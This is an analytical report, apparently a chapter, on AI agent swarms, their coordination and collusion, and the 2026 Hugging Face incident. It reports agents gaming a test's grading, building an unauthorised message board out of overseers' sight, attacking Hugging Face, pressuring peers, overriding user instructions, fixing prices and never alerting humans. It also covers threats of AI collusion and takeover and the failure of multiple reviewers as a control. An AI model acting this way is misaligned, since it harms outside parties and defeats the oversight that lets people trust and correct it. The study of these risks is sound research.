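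Naam expects to revise this view as evidence comes in. He says there are fewer experiments than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. A breakthrough in how well agents divide up problems would undermine his conclusion, although he suspects the limit may lie in the structure of machine-learning problems rather than in the agents. Groups of agents that repeatedly produced conceptual breakthroughs on the hardest problems would also undermine it, but he finds this hard to imagine even from billions of copies of today's models. He treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment and has made predictions about it.

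The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, finds it persuasive but isn't sure how much it matters while models keep improving steadily. People who think the risk comes mainly from intelligence could make the same point. If Naam is right, a swarm of today's models is less dangerous than it looks, but next year's models will start from a higher level of capability.

### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

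The most impressive thing a swarm has done came six weeks before Naam's essay, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. For some 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and a computer has checked it.

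If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. But hours understate how much the agents thought. They produced about 130 billion tokens, which is about 2,200 working years at Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per person per working day. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, or roughly three per agent per hour, so they spent little of their time talking.

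None of this was especially expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest released model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

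This result is weaker evidence against Naam than it looks, because OpenAI changed the model and the number of agents together. Naam doubts that copies of current models can keep producing conceptual breakthroughs like this one, on one of the hardest problems in mathematics. But the agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and the company replaced it with a further-trained version during the effort. Separating the two causes would require running an older model in a swarm of the same size, and the new model alone with the same number of tokens. OpenAI has reported neither comparison.

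People contributed as well. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. They encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches, which made sense because copies are so alike, and later used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them around. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also started with a large hint, because OpenAI gave them a smaller group's recent solution to a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

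There is also a dispute about outside help. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related questions, and rumours about their progress prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

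The Euler result is the best clue to how much the model contributed. Nearly 100 agents solved the problem in about 50 hours, which is at most 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. OpenAI had listed it among the "easier" problems, but its researchers were surprised when the agents solved it. If a hundred agents can do that, the new model must have been very capable even before anyone ran 10,000 copies of it.

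The number of agents may still have been essential. One agent working around the clock would need about a hundred years to put in 880,000 hours, but it would waste less effort than a swarm and so need less time. By Ord's figures, it would take between ten months and six years to match 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, assuming it could keep a coherent line of thought for that long. OpenAI's researchers would probably have replaced the model before it finished. So even if the swarm added only speed, it produced in a week something that its members might never have had the chance to produce separately.

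That makes Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence less important in practice. Against people who are trying to respond, an AI that takes six years to reach an idea may be no more dangerous than one that never reaches it. The distinction still matters for ideas that a single agent could not reach however long it worked, but the Navier–Stokes result doesn't show that the proof was one of these.

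### Changing the model instead

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether a model could break into a realistic simulated company network without human help (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The test compared different models, not different numbers of agents. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

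The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the task, while its successors did so routinely without anybody adding more agents. People who stress general intelligence would predict this. A company that had tested only the older model, and had then limited how many copies could run, would have been unprepared for the newer ones.

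A swarm of the older model might still have succeeded. Such tests involve few attempts, so a model with a fair chance of success on each one can fail them all. A model that succeeded on 20% of its runs would fail twelve in a row about 7% of the time, yet at least one of twenty independent runs would succeed almost 99% of the time. If its chance were one in a thousand, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of at least one success, as in the first example. If its chance were zero, success would have required a better model or a group whose members could build on each other's partial progress. AISI's result is compatible with all three success rates.

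Better models can also make large numbers of runs more affordable. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving the same result would need about a thousand runs per success, so it would be cheaper only if each run cost less than 17 cents.

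## Do more intelligent AIs coordinate better?

Ten thousand agents are only useful if they can organise themselves, so it matters whether more intelligent models also coordinate better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that they do. If they are right, a limit on intelligence would also limit coordination, and the two views describe the same danger. If coordination varies separately from intelligence, copies of a less intelligent model might work together better than copies of a more intelligent one, and tests of individual ability would miss the difference.

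### Why copies might cooperate

Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3.

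Two copies of an AI may be able to do better. If they run the same program on the same inputs, with no randomness, they will make the same choice, so each will get either 3 points or 1. A copy that understands this has a reason to cooperate, though philosophers disagree about how strong that reason is, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Thinking alike can also lead copies to make the same bad choice. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

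Programs can also read each other's code. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other before choosing whether to cooperate. One simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1 point, because the other program would defect. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, even though they play only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

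This arrangement is fragile, because a stray space in the code would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, instead uses programs that search for proofs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

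1. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the formal system that FairBot uses can prove this "if".
2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
3. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

FairBot also protects itself by defecting against any program it can't prove will cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this proof-based cooperation to agents with limited computing power.

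But these results are about programs simple enough to prove theorems about, and nobody knows how to prove what a large neural network will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Today's models can't work out what another AI will do by reading its code, but a much more intelligent AI might learn to, in which case greater intelligence would improve coordination.

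AIs might also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers to serve the owners. Two AIs could merge by creating a third that pursues a combination of their aims. Dai thinks this might suit them much better than it suits companies, presumably because they could build the third AI without interests of its own. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts on similar grounds that AIs will coordinate more easily than people and on a greater scale.

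Bayesian Investor also objected that AIs may have no explicit aims to combine, which seems right about current models. Copies of one model also have less need to combine aims, because they already share whatever aims their training produced, though their instructions can set them at odds.

### Could people prevent collusion?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that whether AIs collude depends largely on how people arrange them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) makes the argument about AIs that only answer questions, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates it for a wider audience. Collusion is hardest when there are many AIs with different histories and opposed objectives, when a single defector can ruin the scheme, and when each AI makes one-off decisions, cannot communicate freely and knows little about the others or its own situation. It is easiest when these conditions are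 reversed, as with a few similar AIs that deal with each other repeatedly.

Drexler adds that good engineering tends to create the second set of conditions. A developer who wants reliable answers has reason to have several different systems propose answers, have others look for faults in them, and give each system only the information it needs.

Suppose twenty AI reviewers check a plan, and any one of them can expose a deception. If each independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, there is only a 12% chance that all twenty do. If they are copies of one model that always make the same decision, the chance is 90%. The safety comes from the reviewers' independence, so adding more copies would add almost none.

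Critics reply that AIs much cleverer than their designers would notice that they could all gain by cooperating and find a way to do it. They wouldn't need to share aims. Two AIs that each wanted to control the world would both prefer an even chance of controlling it to having people shut them down. They might not need to talk either, if each could predict what the others would do.

This reply depends on the AIs knowing enough about one another to make those predictions, which Drexler's restrictions are meant to prevent. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI could do better by siding with people. I find no decisive reason to think Drexler is wrong about carefully arranged question-answering systems.

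Working agents, by contrast, are often copies of one model, and they share files and messages for days at a time. Large numbers also hinder collusion only if every agent has to take part, and a swarm of a hundred thousand could lose a thousand members with little effect on its ability to collude.

### The solipsism argument

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that greater capability will produce cooperation. They criticize the way developers train AI as solipsistic, because it treats the world as something that doesn't respond. Developers train a model on fixed data, tune it against a fixed measure of quality, and score it on fixed benchmarks.

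In the usual mathematics, P(s′|s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when an AI takes action a in state s, and it doesn't depend on the AI's policy, π. Once people and other AIs adapt to the policy, the chance becomes P_π(s′|s, a), and what the AI learned in training may no longer hold. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining, because the harder an AI exploits a pattern in others' past behaviour, the more reason they have to change it.

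They imagine three competing AI booking services that reserve restaurant tables they may not need, so that their users can get seats. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants, even though each AI has done its job well.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that even a very intelligent AI could predict these reactions: a powerful new AI creates situations without precedent, people change their behaviour when they know something is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that even perfect prediction would not give the people affected a say. This last point is a good reason to object to such an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would fail.

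They also reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative AIs. Competition rewards cooperation when the same parties meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, but a developer can retrain an AI or release it under another name.

The argument is strongest as a warning about one method of training. Developers could instead train models alongside other models that adapt, and Trivedi and colleagues want them to test models that way. The argument is also less reassuring about takeover than the title suggests. By cooperation, they mean how a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. An AI that was very bad at this could still work smoothly with its own copies, and price-fixing counts as excellent coordination under this report's definition.

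### Sharing code and sharing facts

The August 2026 study in which Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws also compared how well different models work in groups. In its game-building experiment, each group of 10 to 80 agents ran on one of five models. The researchers measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared version of the game, and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

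In groups of 80, agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a good deal of shared work.

Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models, but it belongs to a cheaper and less capable line than Mythos Preview, so the best coordinator was not the most intelligent model. But five models are too few to establish a pattern, and keeping to one's own files can be a sensible way to divide work. The result is better evidence that the models had different working habits than that Mythos Preview was bad at teamwork.

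Another experiment ties coordination to intelligence much more closely. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Over 400 trials for each model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models.

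A single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right, whichever model it ran on. The weaker models could therefore judge the evidence, but their groups failed because agents didn't share it or didn't listen to each other. Testing only single agents would have shown almost no difference between models whose groups performed very differently. Anthropic reports that group performance rose with intelligence, but the single-agent version of the task could not measure what Mythos 5 had gained.

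Agents that listen to others can also be misled. In a further test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped enough for the agent to work out who was lying, but nobody warned it that a scout might lie. Newer models did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

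Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes misplaced trust over a longer period in the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents running different models pursue shared goals and talk in a group chat. During one game, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally told the chat that it was that day's saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but the denial was so confident that the group began to doubt its own evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. Kozobarich expects better models to be better workers, but does not expect this to automatically make them work better as a group.

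### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested what copies of a model do when their instructions conflict. Three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the test 120 times for each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents, which were copies of it, were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work. Reasoning in the same way was not enough to make cooperation easy for the copies. The models differed in how the conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent forced the others out or didn't end at all.

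Agents that reached a truce often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. But agents running more capable models did not reliably reach a truce more peacefully. Those running the Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, which is little use if the other side has no chance to recover. Anthropic concludes that "Models more capable in execution are not necessarily more coordinated", and notes that they can also use force sooner.

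In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament to see which language produced the fastest software. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents conceded gracefully, even though their users had told them to do something else. This was impressive coordination, but it also shows that an agreement among agents can override their users' instructions.

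### Coordination that takes very little

Agents found it much easier to fix prices than to share code. Groups of three to eight agents sold the same goods, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

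This fits Drexler's conditions well. The sellers were few and similar, met repeatedly, and could see what the others did. They needed neither private messages nor exceptional intelligence to coordinate, so a rule against private messages would not have stopped them. The pricing programs at German petrol stations seem to have raised profits in the same way.

Some apparent coordination requires even less. The 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name had not agreed on it, and neither had the writing workshop agents that repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Such conformity can help a group, because members who think alike can guess what the others will do. It also makes them prone to correlated failures. More intelligence would make each mistake less likely, but it would not make the copies more independent.

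Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". This slightly overstates the results, since the most capable model was by far the best at pooling facts and also did very well at spotting liars and ending conflicts. The experiments do show that a model can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another, and that a harmful kind of coordination may require almost none of them.

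### Ability and willingness

Being able to coordinate is also different from being willing to. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In games that reward players for coordinating their choices, the models scored between 62 and 85%. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by betraying the other, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

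The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the changes. But larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones from the same company and generation. The cheapest Claude models cooperated about 40% of the time and the frontier ones about 70%. Intelligence may therefore make models more cooperative, but training can easily outweigh its effect.

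*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate even when they have nothing to gain from betrayal. Ten agents running the same model held different pieces of information and needed each other's pieces to complete tasks. Asking and sharing carried no penalty, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple policy of asking for what you need, sending what others ask for and submitting finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 (17% of that number), while the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

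To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When o3 made the requests and software answered all of them, o3 reached 95% of the best possible score, so it understood the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%, because it withheld information even though it would have lost nothing by sharing. Models with this problem did better when they were given a small bonus for sharing, while models that were willing to share but incompetent did better with explicit instructions.

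Across the eight models, the correlation between capability and group performance was only 0.16. This is weak evidence, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and all eight date from 2025. The o3 result is more convincing than the correlation, since it shows that a capable model can fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to competence.

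Willingness can also depend on which other agents an agent lives with. In *Emergence World* (2026), a long-running simulation, agents running Grok broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with other companies' models. Claude agents committed no violations among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed population, though three is too few to mean much. Testing a model alone, or only with its own copies, may therefore poorly predict how it will behave in a mixed population.

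### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest mixed population that researchers have studied. It is the social network where *Superminds Test* found that agents often failed at trivial coordination. It opened in January 2026, and its agents seemed to form a society within days. They discussed government, set up markets and founded a religion about lobsters. But *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that among 27,269 agents, only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, and 89% of comments replied to the original post instead of to another comment.

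People were behind much of what looked like coordination. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) treats irregular posting as a sign that a person is prompting them. Of the agents with enough posts to classify, about 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li traced, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Timing is only indirect evidence, but Zhang and colleagues also found signs that 13.7% of agents belonged to clusters with a single owner. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

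These studies cover only Moltbook's first two weeks, when it was full of publicity seekers. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers six months, with 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, and compares Moltbook with Reddit in 2008. Moltbook's agents still mostly broadcast to each other instead of having conversations. Their communities were less distinct from one another than Reddit's and drifted further from the topics in their names.

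Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on Moltbook barely changed what they wrote in response to others, and that no lasting leaders emerged. They conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to create a society. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook shows many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. Both findings can be true, because a large group can produce such regularities even if its members hardly influence each other.

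Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, blames the agents' hollow interaction on the lack of a common task. According to Simon, even *Form Without Function* (2026), one of the most sceptical studies of the site, acknowledges that the interaction becomes less hollow when the agents' instructions change.

Giving agents a common task isn't enough to make them coordinate well either. Simon cites Silo-Bench, which tests whether agents can combine information divided among them. In more than 1,600 runs, agents running frontier models talked a lot but often failed to reach a correct joint answer, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks. Simon also distinguishes how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authorised bounds. A group could coordinate efficiently while acting on a false belief or doing work it wasn't authorised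 to do.

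## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test case

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 found a shared message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

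Unlike the agents on Moltbook, these agents organised themselves for a common purpose without being asked. The incident is probably the best evidence so far of what agents can organise by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence of why they did it, because it was not an experiment.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They found that the agents on the board usually had tasks with no legitimate solution and tried to get a passing score anyway. Most already had the right answers, but had concluded from a published paper that the grading would also check how they got them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

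The agents were wrong about the grading. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answers, so the attack did not improve any agent's score. Any agent with the right answer could have passed by submitting it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. This was a correlated failure, since the agents mostly shared a model, relied on the same paper and told newcomers what they had concluded.

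### How the agents organised themselves

The board began when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents with the same task formed teams, and larger projects drew in dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks. The agents addressed nearly 25,000 of their roughly 63,000 messages to particular recipients, and Wijk and colleagues suspect the true number is much higher. These agents conversed with one another much more than those on Moltbook did, as Simon would expect of agents with a common task.

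The agent that came closest to being in charge arrived about ten hours after the board began. While it was active, it sent an estimated 10% of all assignments. Its share fell from about 20% on its first day to 5% two days later. Agents that took on its assignments often delegated parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Other agents sent about 90% of assignments while the coordinator was active, and the attack on Hugging Face had coordinators of its own, so the organization was less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

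Delegation could still go several levels deep. When the coordinator wanted information that only a risky experiment could provide, it put another agent in charge of getting it. That agent recruited volunteers, mostly agents that had nearly used up the computation OpenAI allowed them. One promising volunteer then received suggestions and files from other agents, apparently a dozen or more.

These experiments could crash a volunteer's run or ruin its chance of passing. In an early case, an agent announced a test and never reported back, and within ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat it. Recruiters sometimes pressured volunteers, telling one hesitant agent that its result would save hundreds of others. Another agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early, though it still had a very large budget.

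As that remark suggests, the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, since many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment dropped its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged that the benefit didn't justify the risk. Better evidence of altruism is that agents routinely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and that Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. OpenAI's older model o3 had been much less generous toward copies of itself.

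The agents also adopted rules that let them post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a proposal. When a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer, a teammate with a copy looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The responsible agent later thanked it. The rules didn't always work so well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work.

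Some conventions spread by imitation. On July 9 an agent set up a personal inbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent found the board too crowded, had the same idea, and told its peers. The next agent known to have copied the idea did so within minutes of seeing an inbox, and its inbox eventually held 124 entries. Henrich describes a similar pattern in human culture, where some inventions are lost and others spread.

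### Persistence in practice

The agent that started the board had a limited budget. On the morning of July 9, a newcomer said it had the same task and far more budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". The newcomer used the file to avoid repeating checks and later became the coordinator. The founder had first asked for help with one task, but the newcomer organised more ambitious projects that involved hundreds of agents.

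In practice, persistence required only a written record and another instance that would act on it, and the record could outlast both instances. After July 13, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's practice of signing important messages, which had begun after one agent accidentally impersonated another. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind.

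An inclination can also persist without any record. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6 without understanding what it was, and agents set up new ones two days later. The main model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board. Erasing the messages did not remove any habits the model had acquired, and every new copy started with those habits. The old and new agents did not need a thread of shared context, in Chalmers's sense, to have the same habits.

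Persistence, in the plain sense of not giving up, seems to have come before the cooperation and helped to cause it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger budgets were also more likely to take part. Agents that had run out of ideas but still had budget kept looking, and some of them found each other.

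The group coped less well with a sudden loss. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. By then, all eleven agents that their analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. The remaining agents may have become less active simply because the attack had produced little of use. But a coordinator needs some warning to hand over its role as the founder did, and these coordinators probably had none.

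### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some cases, this is because an agent's run ends when it submits its task, so it can never observe what happens next, while agents that are still running can receive that information. A more intelligent agent working alone would face the same limit, although it might be intelligent enough not to need the information.

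The conclusion is tentative. Wijk and colleagues say that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. The agents were looking for a general way to satisfy the grading but did not find one during the period studied, and some of their coordination may have distracted them. OpenAI is more confident, writing that cooperation amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

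The inquiry also had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The records seem nearly complete, since the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. But nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

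GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", and coordination is what the incident would be evidence for. They could not question the other model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The total message count is therefore much more reliable than the accounts of teamwork or the estimate that one agent sent a tenth of the assignments.

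### A capable model or a capable group?

About 95% of the attackers were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. People who think capability matters most can point to the fact that most of the attackers ran the same model, and to how much depended on individual agents. A single agent made two of the discoveries that led to the attack, and hundreds of others built on them.

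The 95% figure means little, though, unless we know what share of all the agents OpenAI launched ran each model. If 95% of them ran the research model, the same share among the attackers would be no surprise. OpenAI also says that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it was trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. Models of similar scale can still differ in ability. But if the research model did behave differently from GPT-5.6 Sol, its training in collaboration could explain the difference as well as greater intelligence could.

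The most striking facts for the coordination view are the scale of the cooperation and the agents' willingness to help one another at their own expense. Both surprised Cotra, who had expected a handful of agents acting separately and now thinks a later group of this kind could lead to a takeover. The group could also change direction quickly. On July 11, after one agent's discovery, participation in the attack among 533 agents already active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Even the agent that made the two discoveries had started from a request the founder posted, so its skill mattered, but so did being told where to look.

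Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grading and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, the agents joined mainly because they wanted the same thing. Cooperation is much easier then than in a prisoner's dilemma, so the attack shows less about how the agents would behave if their interests conflicted.

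The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The others may then have mostly encouraged it to do what it was inclined to do anyway. The agents did have some influence on each other, however. One agent stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, then carried on after another posted GO with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board, decided that the activity was unethical and refused to take part.

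None of the 1,200 agents told a person what was happening, and at most six considered it. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would was about one in 170,000. Some agents saw no way to contact anyone, which explains part of the silence. The silence also fits Drexler's point that having many reviewers provides safety only if they are independent, since these agents mostly shared a model and could communicate freely with each other.

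Anderson also thinks that cooperation probably helps more in a real attack than it did in Anthropic's search for software flaws. Agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what to look for. Current models rarely connect findings from different fields unless something prompts them to, so a short message from another agent may be more useful than it looks.

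### Trained to cooperate

OpenAI's explanation focuses more on training than on the model's intelligence or the number of agents. Anderson reports that the company thinks subagent training, which teaches agents to work under an orchestrating agent, played an important part in making them defer to each other. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. In that training, a model could launch a few helpers and talk to them through an official tool. On the board, hundreds of agents with different tasks and no common manager did something similar.

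There is some evidence for this. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The explanation would also help account for the contrast with Anthropic's experiment in which copies of a model sabotaged one another. Those copies had conflicting instructions, whereas these agents had similar problems and a habit of treating other agents as colleagues.

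Deference can't fully explain what the agents did, since most of the 100 agents didn't mention an assignment and some ignored requests to pause. Deference also didn't always make matters worse. One agent wanted to email a stranger to request access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

If OpenAI is right, the agents cooperated because developers had trained them to, not because they had become intelligent enough to see the advantage. That would support the finding that how readily a model cooperates depends heavily on its training. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' collusion, because the industry is building agents to collaborate (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people's agents can work together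 through a shared message board.

A smaller incident suggests that other developers' models can behave this way too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing what it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

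At least two companies' models have passed work between runs that were supposed to be separate. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. The incident also doesn't show that models cooperate without special training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, and would worry more if the behaviour were a general strategy that models learn in order to succeed at tasks.

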